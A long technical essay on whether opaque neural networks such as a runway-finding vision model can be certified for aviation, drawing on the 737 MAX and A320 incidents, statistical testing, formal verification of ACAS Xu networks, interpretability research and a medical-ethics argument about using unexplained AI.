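Boeing had considered the possibility of an unwanted MCAS activation, and its hazard assessment rated one in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe therefore did not apply, and a design that relied on one sensor could pass. In giving this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct it with the switches on the control column and, if it continued, cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

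American investigators later found that Boeing had tested this assumption about pilots in a simulator by moving only the stabiliser. The sessions did not reproduce the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that a false sensor reading also sets off. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing assumed, but it was far from certain that they would.

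The MAX's engineers, unlike those of the A330 and the 787, could explain exactly why the software behaved as it did. But they lacked a realistic idea of how often crews would fail to correct it, and of how several alarms at once would make that failure more likely.

After the Lion Air crash, the MAX stayed in service. Boeing and the FAA soon knew that a false sensor reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and they reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping it. This relied on the same assumption about pilots that had just proved wrong, and it proved wrong again less than five months later, when a second MAX crashed. Authorities around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not allow it back into service until November 2020. By then MCAS compared both angle-of-attack sensors, acted only once each time the angle became high, and could no longer overpower the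 pilots. Crews also had to train for the fault in a simulator.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself near Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short preliminary account from the French accident investigation agency (BEA), reports that the movement probably began as control passed between two of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, and that the autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

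Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The SCSC Newsletter (2026), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes the suspected mechanism as a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. However, SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, notes that no solar proton storm was under way in late October and reports that most specialists think a cosmic ray was the more likely cause.

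The A320 had always been exposed to high-energy particles, but EASA attributes the susceptibility to a software update. It is less obvious how an update could make a computer more sensitive to radiation. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor speculated, as an outsider, that a condition tested in the new code could be more vulnerable to a changed bit than anything in the old code.

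The remedy was to go back to the previous software version or fit a computer that had it. Airbus recalled around 6,000 aircraft worldwide, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change, at roughly three hours of labour each. Airlines had to do the work before an aircraft's next flight, but could first fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could make the change.

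EASA and the FAA acted within a month of the incident, well before anyone had established the cause. The NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order that July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. Waiting for proof would have been hard to justify when the danger was so serious and the remedy so cheap.

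Before the incident, nobody knew that the new version was susceptible under these conditions. Afterwards, the authorities had a plausible but incomplete explanation and only one event from which to estimate how often the failure would occur. That was enough to act on, because there was an earlier version without the problem to go back to. The maker of a frozen network could do the same if it had kept the previous model and that model had a good record of its own.

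### What DO-178C's record covers

Supporters of conventional software can cite Levy and Perl (2026), who write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under the DO-178 standard, whose current version is DO-178C.

The claim that software has never brought down an airliner can be true only if correctly implementing unsafe requirements doesn't count as a software failure. In the MAX crashes, MCAS did what its requirements said, and those requirements let it act on one sensor and push the nose down repeatedly. DO-178C mainly governs the step from requirements to working code, while the system-level process in ARP4754B covers whether the requirements make the aircraft safe. DO-178C can fairly be defended on the grounds that the MAX went wrong at the system level, but that doesn't show that software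 has never brought down an airliner, since neither crash would have happened in that way without MCAS.

Counting only crashes also excludes accidents like Qantas 72, in which 119 people were injured but the plane landed. The ATSB described the fault as a design limitation, and the flight control software had been through testing and simulation meant to check the requirements themselves.

The record is therefore good evidence that careful developers can turn requirements into code without deadly mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they start with the right requirements. Training images stand in for the runway-finding network's detailed requirements, so using a learned model moves much of the risk from coding, where the standard has an excellent record, to specification, where the MAX failed.

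### The argument from existing practice

A supporter of learned models can argue from the four cases that we already fly aircraft we do not fully understand, so a lack of full understanding is no reason to refuse a neural network. This argument succeeds against anyone who demands complete understanding before approval, because none of these aircraft would have met that demand when it entered service, and the 787 still did not meet it when it returned to service.

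These accidents do not show that a network deserves approval. The engineers thought they understood the equipment well enough, and they were mistaken. Investigators treated these gaps in understanding as faults to correct. The NTSB, for example, concluded that Boeing should have made more cautious assumptions about a battery technology with so little history on aircraft. A company that submits a runway-finding network, by contrast, knows in advance that it cannot explain many of the network's errors, and past mistakes are weak precedents for deliberately accepting that.

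The occasions when authorities knowingly let aircraft fly with an unexplained fault are better precedents. Each time, they had something that should prevent the same harm. For the A330 after October 2008, it was a procedure and then a more tolerant algorithm. For the 787 after April 2013, it was a steel enclosure, and for the A320 after November 2025, an older version of the software. These protections were not equally good. The A330 procedure depended on pilots, and Airbus had to revise it twice. Between the MAX's two crashes, people had a better explanation of its fault than anyone has ever had of the 787's short circuits, but they had no adequate protection against it.

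Of the four cases, only the MAX fully fits the standard reply to the argument, which is that investigators can trace a conventional fault to its cause and correct it but cannot do the same for a network's errors. Investigators traced the A330's false data to a processor and each 787 battery failure to one or two cells, but could get no further. The maker of a network could trace an error about as far by showing that the network, and not the camera or the database, produced the wrong position. The maker would also have one advantage, because engineers can replay a frozen network's failure from the recorded image, whereas the A330's faulty unit worked normally after a restart.

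A narrower version of the reply holds up better. Engineers who repair conventional software can often explain why the repair will work in untested cases. Anyone who reads the A330's new algorithm can work out how it handles spikes 1.2 seconds apart, or at other intervals. Suppose Daedalean's developers added pictures of rivers with bridges to the training data, and the retrained network then ignored the river in Florida. They would have corrected that error and probably some similar ones. But they could not tell from the parameters whether the network would also ignore a canal with two locks, or whether it had begun to miss real runways beside rivers. They would have to test it on more images, and they still would not know how it handles the images they left out.

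The developers could also leave the network unchanged and catch its errors with a separate check. If the aircraft's rough position is known, a few lines of ordinary code could reject any "runway" far from every runway in the onboard database. This check would reject nearly every river in the world, including those that nobody has photographed, and the developers would not need to explain the network's mistake. Airbus and Boeing took the same approach when they built protection around a part they could not explain. But it works only for errors that other equipment can detect. If the network found the right runway but placed it 200 metres too far away, the check would accept the result.

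## Finding the limits of a learned model

Before the runway-finding network flies, its developers have to find the errors that a database check would miss. Running every possible image through it is out of the question, even if the images are only 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey:

256^10,000 ≈ 10^24,082 possible images.

Restricting the test to realistic scenes still leaves a very large number of possible images. If the developers describe a landing approach by ten factors, such as distance, haze and the height of the sun, and allow ten values for each, there are ten billion images per runway, and that count ignores differences in rivers, trees and parked lorries.

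Developers look for a learned model's limits by testing it on sample inputs, searching for inputs that make it fail and, where they can, proving how it will behave. EASA commissioned a two-year study of these methods from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA's final report, *MLEAP* (2024), covers trials on three applications: transcribing air traffic control radio, spotting aircraft damage in photographs and avoiding collisions between drones. *MLEAP* found no method that was enough by itself.

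### How much a test set can guarantee

The usual starting point is a set of test images that the developers kept out of training. A result from probability theory, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of images they need:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured error rate and the true one, and δ is the acceptable chance that the gap is larger than ε. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the formula to a network that detects "no entry" signs at airports. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires 26,393 images.

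The formula holds for a frozen network of any size and can be used without understanding how the network works. But 1.2 percentage points is a wide margin by aviation's standards. Narrowing it to one in 10,000 would take about 380 million images, and the rates that apply to catastrophic failure conditions are far smaller than that.

The images must also be independent and match the mix of images the network will receive in service. The 500 or so images from one approach show the same runway in the same light, so they are closer to one sample than to 500. Developers must not use the test set to improve the network. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, warn that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control how they do this. If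 a team tries fifty networks and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

Some researchers try to get a guarantee from the training images instead. This guarantee is a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the difference between the average error in training and the average error in service. It is harder to obtain because training fits the parameters to those same images. The bound has to allow for all the networks that training might have produced, and for a large network it can be so loose that it permits an error rate of 100%. The MLEAP team obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. They also report that networks that perform better tend to score worse on some measures meant to predict good performance on new data.

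### Results by condition

An average can hide a dangerous weakness, so developers also break the results down. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Condition | Test images | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear midday | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Haze | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Low sun, dry runway | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Low sun, wet runway | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |

The last condition is clearly a problem, but ten images are too few to estimate its error rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%.

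The developers can collect more images of low sun on wet runways, but the test set then no longer has the same mix as real flights. They can correct for this by weighting each condition's error rate by how often the condition occurs in service:

overall error rate = sum of (share of service × error rate in that condition).

This requires knowing the shares. It also requires many more images with each added factor. Five factors with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, and 26,393 images for each would total about 27 million.

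Developers can only break results down by conditions they have thought to record, and this problem is harder to fix. Nobody would have labelled test images "river with two bridges" before the Florida flights. If a misleading cue appears in both the training and the test images, a network that relies on it could score well in every row of the table.

The MLEAP team looked for ways to measure whether a data set is complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect this, drew on over 80 publications and tried the most promising methods. None of the methods isolated even a few of the factors, and all needed expert interpretation. The difficulty is partly inherent, because measuring what is missing from a data set requires knowing everything it could have contained. The team recommends using the declared operating envelope to decide which data to collect, then using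 the trained model's errors to find gaps. This approach is sensible, but it still depends on a person recognising what the envelope contains.

### Noise and deliberate perturbation

Robustness tests start from an image with a known answer and change it in ways that should not affect that answer. The changes range from noise in individual pixels to different weather across the whole scene. Testers then measure how much the network's output changes.

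Random noise is a fairly gentle test because its effects largely cancel. A simple calculation might add some of the 16,384 pixel values in a 128-by-128 image and subtract the others. If noise randomly raises or lowers every pixel by one brightness level, the result typically moves by about √16,384 = 128. But somebody who knows which pixels are added can raise those and lower the rest by one level each, which moves the result by 16,384, or 128 times as much. A neural network is more complicated than one sum, but many small effects can add up in it in a similar way.

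Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. They can find one with much the same calculation used in training, but they adjust the image's pixels instead of the model's parameters. This test is useful because it shows how similar an image the model gets wrong can be to one it gets right, even though an attacker who can alter individual pixels inside an aircraft's camera system is not the most likely danger on a landing approach.

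A network's response to worst-case perturbations is a poor guide to how often it will fail. The worst perturbation may never arise naturally, and a network that resists tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when a cloud's shadow darkens half the runway. According to the MLEAP team, most of the robustness properties that anyone can currently verify are local, meaning that they apply only to inputs close to a particular example. A thousand successful checks therefore cover only inputs close to those thousand examples, and most images from an ordinary flight will fall outside that range.

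### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator lets developers test approaches that nobody has flown. They can use a search program to find settings that cause large errors. The program renders an approach, measures the error in the network's output, changes the settings slightly and keeps the changes that increase the error. Suppose, for illustration, that the position error is 5 metres with the sun 20 degrees above the horizon, 40 metres at 8 degrees, and 200 metres at 8 degrees with a wet runway. The search has found a triggering condition in three steps that random testing might have taken weeks to find.

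The proportion of failures in such a search is not a failure rate, because the program was looking for failures. To calculate one, developers would again need to know how often each combination of settings occurs. A search that finds no failures may have stopped too early or started in the wrong place.

The simulator also limits what the search can find. A search using an idealised camera would not have revealed the exposure problem from the evening flight in Florida, however long it ran. Developers therefore need real images to confirm the failures they find and to check that the simulator has not left out something important. I would trust a failure that also appears in real images much more than a clean result from simulation alone.

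### The collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification aims for a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a region. The best-known example in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that has no camera. Its original logic is a very large table.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the part of the table that deals with turns. Seven variables describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. For each combination, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

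The table holds five scores for each of 120 million combinations, or 600 million scores in all. Even after engineers shrank it by a factor of 180, it takes up more than 2 gigabytes. To fit on older certified aircraft computers, it would have to be under about 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold.

Even a close copy of the scores could give different advice, because two advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can reverse their order. Trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. A measure with larger penalties for errors that could change the best advisory raised this to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation, partly because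 it smoothed out the jumps between the table's entries. But good average results do not rule out a dangerous turn in a particular encounter.

### Proving a property over a whole region

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with a program that can rule out such cases. Each network takes five numbers as input and contains 300 ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero.

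The program takes a property, such as "in this region, the network never gives this advice", and searches for an input that violates it. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

Without the ReLUs, this would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method solves efficiently. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so checking every combination of cases for 300 ReLUs could mean solving 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, separate problems. Reluplex avoids most of this work by ignoring the ReLU rule at first and repairing violations as it goes.

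A tiny network from the paper can illustrate the procedure. It has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose engineers want to prove that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

1. The solver assumes the opposite, that y is at least 1.5 for some x in this range.
2. It ignores the two "max" rules and finds values that fit everything else, such as x = 0.5, h₁ = 1.5, h₂ = 0 and y = 1.5.
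3. It notices that h₁ should be 0.5 and corrects it. Now y is 0.5, which is too small, so it tries other values.
4. If the repairs keep failing, it splits the problem. When x is zero or more, y = x, which is at most 1. When x is negative, y = x again, which is below zero. Neither case reaches 1.5, so the property holds.

The proof covers infinitely many values of x, including those nobody would have tested. If the solver had found values that satisfied all the rules, they would have been a counterexample that engineers could run through the network.

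Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For example, a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advice. These proofs apply to particular networks and input regions.

Other properties turned out to be false. The paper lists ten properties that the networks should have, according to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). One concerns a distant and much slower aircraft. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) specifies that the other aircraft is at least 55,947.961 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. These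 networks choose the advice with the lowest score, and the property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst-rated advice.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that this property fails in 34 of the 45 networks. An ordinary verifier stops at one counterexample, so it doesn't show whether the fault is rare or affects half the region. The same paper reports a count of at least 23,547 violations in one network, with inputs rounded to three decimal places.

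In a counterexample of this kind, the model rates "clear of conflict" as the worst advice while the other aircraft is still 17 kilometres away, so the drone makes a turn it probably did not need. A violation near a collision would matter much more. Verification establishes whether a property holds, but engineers still need the hazard assessment to judge what a violation would do to the aircraft.

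### Rounding errors

Mathematical proofs usually assume exact numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains why the order of operations matters with the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which can come out as 0 in the standard double-precision format because the computer rounds away the 1 before it subtracts. Subtracting first gives the right answer, 1. Different computers may add up the same network's numbers in different orders, so a proof about the network with exact arithmetic may not hold for the program on the aircraft.

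Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verified guarantee can fail in practice. A verifier had "proved" that small changes to an input could not alter a network's output, but they searched systematically for inputs that broke this guarantee and found some. The mathematics was sound for exact numbers, but the verifier had not accounted properly for rounding.

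A verifier can allow for the worst possible rounding error, but then it fails to prove some true properties. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, published a year later by the same researchers, describes a simpler remedy for ACAS Xu. The system rounds its inputs to a fixed grid, so engineers can run the actual program on every grid point and record its outputs. This method doesn't rely on a proof that rounding errors could undermine, because the engineers have seen every output the system can produce in flight.

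### Storing the exceptions

If engineers can check every grid point, they can also correct every mistake they find there. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied this approach, called Safety Nets, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). A neural network learns the collision-avoidance table. Engineers then compare the network with the table at every grid point and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

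The study used simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The researchers compared three types of network unit, several network sizes and two ways of encoding the answers, and trained each configuration five times. They used the whole table for both training and testing. This was valid because the table covers every input on the grid and the network is meant to memorise it, though it would normally be a serious mistake.

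| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Even the worst network in the study would give a correct system, because the exceptions table would grow to cover its mistakes. Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach directly satisfies several of EASA's learning assurance objectives. The engineers have checked every input the network can receive, so they don't have to estimate how well it performs on unseen inputs.

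The guarantee is strong but applies only at the grid points, and what happens between them depends on rounding. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method that instead proved agreement over continuous regions. The simplified horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the real range of conditions at similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion points for each part of ACAS Xu, roughly 20,000 times as many as in the study.

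The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a table of at least 4 GiB that belongs to a fuller system. The simplified vertical system has about 36 million grid points, so a table storing only the best advice for each, at one byte apiece, would take about 35 MiB. The Safety Net takes 223 MiB, though the researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce this to about 20 MiB. The method has not yet been shown to save much memory on a full-sized system.

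The system is also only as good as its table. If the table recommends a bad turn, the Safety Net will reproduce it exactly, much as MCAS carried out its unsafe requirements.

### Why camera images are different

ACAS Xu is a favourable case because it has only a handful of numerical inputs, and an existing table defines the right answer for each combination. The runway-finding network has thousands of inputs and no such table.

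Even if every pixel were rounded to black or white, there would be about 10^3,010 possible 100-by-100 images, too many to test one by one. Formal solvers also struggle with large networks. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. Vision networks are usually far larger than the 300-unit networks they tested.

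Faster computers and better solvers may ease the problem of size, but they would not supply the missing specification. Geometry can specify the correct output, because a formula can predict where the runway's corners should appear in the picture from the aircraft's position and the runway's dimensions. But nobody has a formula that separates images that show a runway from those that don't. It would have to accept runways with worn paint, snow, tyre marks or the shadow of a hangar, and reject a straight road or a river between two bridges.

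Engineers can still prove more modest statements, such as "If no pixel in this photograph changes by more than two brightness levels, no predicted runway corner moves by more than two pixels." This statement is precise because it refers to one photograph that a person has already labelled. Engineers could also write equations for how a simulated runway appears from different positions and try to prove that the network handles every image those equations produce. That proof would cover much more than small changes to one photograph, but it would apply only to the simulated runway, and someone would still have to show that real runways look sufficiently like it.

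### From image errors to hazards

None of these methods directly gives the probability a fault tree requires, which is that of a failure condition such as misleading guidance on a landing. Pai offers a way to connect these methods to fault trees, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign.

Pai argues that a deterministic network can have a failure probability because the situations it encounters vary, even though the same image always produces the same result. The probability of an error is the combined probability of all the inputs on which the network is wrong. Fault trees usually include only hardware failures as basic events, but adding this error as a basic event makes the network's contribution explicit.

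The safety assessment allows the sign detector to miss a sign on no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. It has time to examine 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them, so a miss requires at least 7 errors. If errors in different images are independent and each has probability p, the chance of a missed sign is

P = sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12−k),

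where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. With p = 0.1, P is about 5 in 100,000, comfortably within the target. A detector that misses the sign in every tenth image could therefore be good enough.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. He assumes independence to set requirements, but insists that developers verify the finished system with realistic, correlated images. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and detects the others every time. It meets the requirement of a 10% miss rate per image, but it misses 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Only a test of the whole detector on many different signs would reveal this. Pai also assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a sign, which leaves out errors like the river in Florida.

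The same calculation for the runway-finding network shows how much depends on independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network misplaces the runway in one image in a hundred, and that the autopilot receives misleading guidance if this happens in at least 7 of 12 successive images. If the errors are independent, the probability for one group of 12 is about

792 × 0.01^7 × 0.99^5 ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹².

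An approach with 500 images contains about 42 such groups, so the probability per landing is roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is below the 10⁻⁹ limit for a catastrophic failure condition, even though the network is only 99% accurate.

Suppose instead that the network gets every dusk image wrong and every other image right, and that one landing in a hundred takes place at dusk. The network is still 99% accurate, but the probability of misleading guidance is 10⁻² per landing. This is a thousand times the 10⁻⁵ limit for a major failure condition, the illustrative grade for the pilot's display, and ten million times the limit for the autopilot.

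Real networks will probably fall between these extremes, but for the autopilot the difference between them is so large that an average error rate is almost useless on its own. Unless other equipment catches the errors, all the conditions in which the network reliably fails would together have to occur on fewer than one landing in a billion. The developers could try to estimate how often a known condition such as dusk occurs, but they cannot estimate this for conditions they have not discovered.

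## Mechanistic understanding and medicine's practice of doing without it

Engineers who knew how the runway-finding network arrives at its answers might predict some of the conditions that trigger its failures before any aircraft encountered them. But doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain, and some ethicists argue that doctors can use opaque AI on similar terms.

### What counts as mechanistic understanding

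Mechanistic understanding is a causal account of how a system's internal workings produce its outputs, good enough to predict what the system will do in untested cases. It need not cover every parameter, just as a mechanic can predict how a leaking brake line will affect a car without tracking each drop of fluid.

An explanation on a screen can fall well short of this. Suppose the pilot's display coloured the parts of the camera image that most influenced the network. The colours would not show how the network used those parts. On a normal approach the runway would light up, and the pilot might conclude that the network recognises runways. Over Florida, the river and its two bridges might have lit up just as brightly.

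Other explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, quoted by HealthExec, point out that the opaque model still makes the decisions. If the two models agree on 98 inputs out of 100, the two inputs where they differ may be the ones that matter. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* reasonably argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand what a system does and make better decisions with it. But that benefit depends on a person reading the explanation, so it doesn't extend to an autopilot.

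An engineer may find a signal inside the network that rises whenever a runway is in view, but this correlation doesn't show that the signal affects the network's output. To show that, the engineer has to change the signal and see whether the output changes as expected.

A forecast can be reliable even if the forecaster doesn't know the causes of what it predicts. But without knowing where a network's errors come from, nobody can tell whether its uncertainty estimates will stay accurate with a new camera or in a snowy winter.

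A causal account would help most with cases outside the test set. If engineers knew that the network locates the near end of a runway from a sharp change in brightness, they could predict trouble where sand has drifted over that end, even if the test set had no photograph of such a runway. They could also discover that the network succeeds for the wrong reason, for example because it detects hangars.

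The same knowledge would make repairs more trustworthy, because engineers could change the faulty step and work out what else depends on it. It would also help them decide whether to extend an approval from daylight to dusk. They could check whether the brightness change the network needs is still there after sunset.

### What interpretability research can establish

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internals of trained networks for accounts of this kind. They look for internal signals that track something a person can name, such as a runway edge, and for circuits, connected groups of units that carry out one step of a calculation. They then suppress or alter a signal to test whether it has the effect they expect.

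The results so far are partial. The closest to the landing problem is probably Valentin and colleagues' finding that their network's final step relies mostly on runway structure. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes current research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks. Applying the methods to real problems takes a lot of labour and is often technically infeasible, and results from toy models may not carry over to large ones. The methods have also been little used outside research.

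Researchers also lack an accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the network, complete, or useful. According to the review, people can interpret the same circuit in several ways. One engineer might describe a circuit as "finds runway edges" and another as "finds any pale strip that narrows with distance". Both descriptions could fit every runway in the test set but lead to opposite predictions about whether the circuit would respond to a straight concrete road.

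An incomplete account is a particular problem for aviation. Even if an account covered 99% of what determines the network's output on ordinary approaches, the rare errors that worry an aircraft maker could all come from the other 1%.

Interpretability is therefore better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Evidence that a network depends on hangars would be a good reason to reject it, even if we didn't understand the rest of the network. Finding that it uses runway edges is a weaker reason to approve it, because the network may rely on other signals when an image is unusual.

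Better interpretability methods could narrow this gap. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that Apollo Research compiled for the funder Schmidt Sciences, progress in the field should provide greater assurance about AI systems, but only after conceptual and practical improvements. A company that wants to certify a landing system today cannot count on those improvements.

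### London's argument

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not insist on explanations from AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine often works without knowledge of mechanisms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.
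2. Careful trials can show that a treatment works, and they are often more reliable than theories about why it should. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.
3. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. When they adapt a treatment to an unusual patient, they may be unable to say which facts they relied on or whether a colleague would agree.
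4. Where causal knowledge is this poor, demonstrated accuracy can justify using an opaque AI system. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it may cost lives.

The first premise is historically accurate, and London could have added general anaesthetics, which doctors used for generations without a settled account of how they work. The second is also well supported. London cites a beta-carotene trial that researchers stopped early because people at high risk of lung cancer developed cancer and died more often if they took it.

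The third premise gives the argument less support. A doctor whose reasoning is opaque can still answer questions and notice that a patient looks wrong. Doctors also usually make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of a frozen model makes the same mistake on the same input. But researchers can test a frozen model on thousands of recorded cases, and few doctors would agree to so long a test.

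London's conclusion also comes with conditions that are easy to forget when citing the aspirin example. He wants developers to validate a system for one specific task, on several data sets that reflect the variety of real use. Before routine use, they should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals should then keep auditing it.

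London also contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Aircraft design looks much more like bridge building than like psychiatry, but a vision-based landing system has elements of both. Engineers can explain how a position error would take the aircraft off the runway, and they can inspect the geometry code that turns the network's output into a position as readily as a bridge calculation. Only the network's step from pixels to runway outline is like lithium, which works by a mechanism that experts can't fully explain. London's argument gives no reason to relax the demand for explanations of the other parts.

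### A model that treated asthma as good news

London's critics often cite a pneumonia model from the mid-1990s. American researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers compared several kinds of model.

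Such comparisons often use the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one data set the neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, reached 0.77.

Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk to below average. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

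The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule too, because they were trained on the same records, but nobody found the rule inside them. The researchers knew several ways to correct it but could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care that made pregnancy look protective. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients, and the neural networks never reached a clinical trial.

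Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients of whom 1,542 had died. They used a model that gives each fact its own contribution to the patient's risk score:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs, such as age and cancer.

The model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs. A doctor can read each single term as a graph. Being under 50 contributes about −0.25 to the risk score, and being 85 or older contributes about +0.35. The model again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. An expert can delete or redraw a suspicious graph.

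London replies that the original pattern was right about who dies under standard care but wrong about who needs care. He therefore argues for using a model only for the decision on which someone has validated it. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describing the unrepaired model as right for an insurer but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

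The remaining disagreement is over how to find such a problem. A held-out test set could not have exposed it, because the asthma patients in it had received intensive care too. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice might have exposed it, but only by sending people with asthma home. Reading the model was safer and cheaper. It worked because medically trained readers found the rule odd. They might have missed a false rule that sounded sensible.

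For the runway-finding network, past decisions do not distort the correct answers the way intensive care distorted the death records, because a runway stays in the same place whatever a pilot does. The network can still learn misleading cues from its pictures.

### Whether accuracy requires an opaque model

London's warning about lost accuracy applies only if readable models are less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that people can understand instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision has ever needed an opaque model.

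The pneumonia results give this view some support. On the 14,199 patients, the readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model came very close to matching them.

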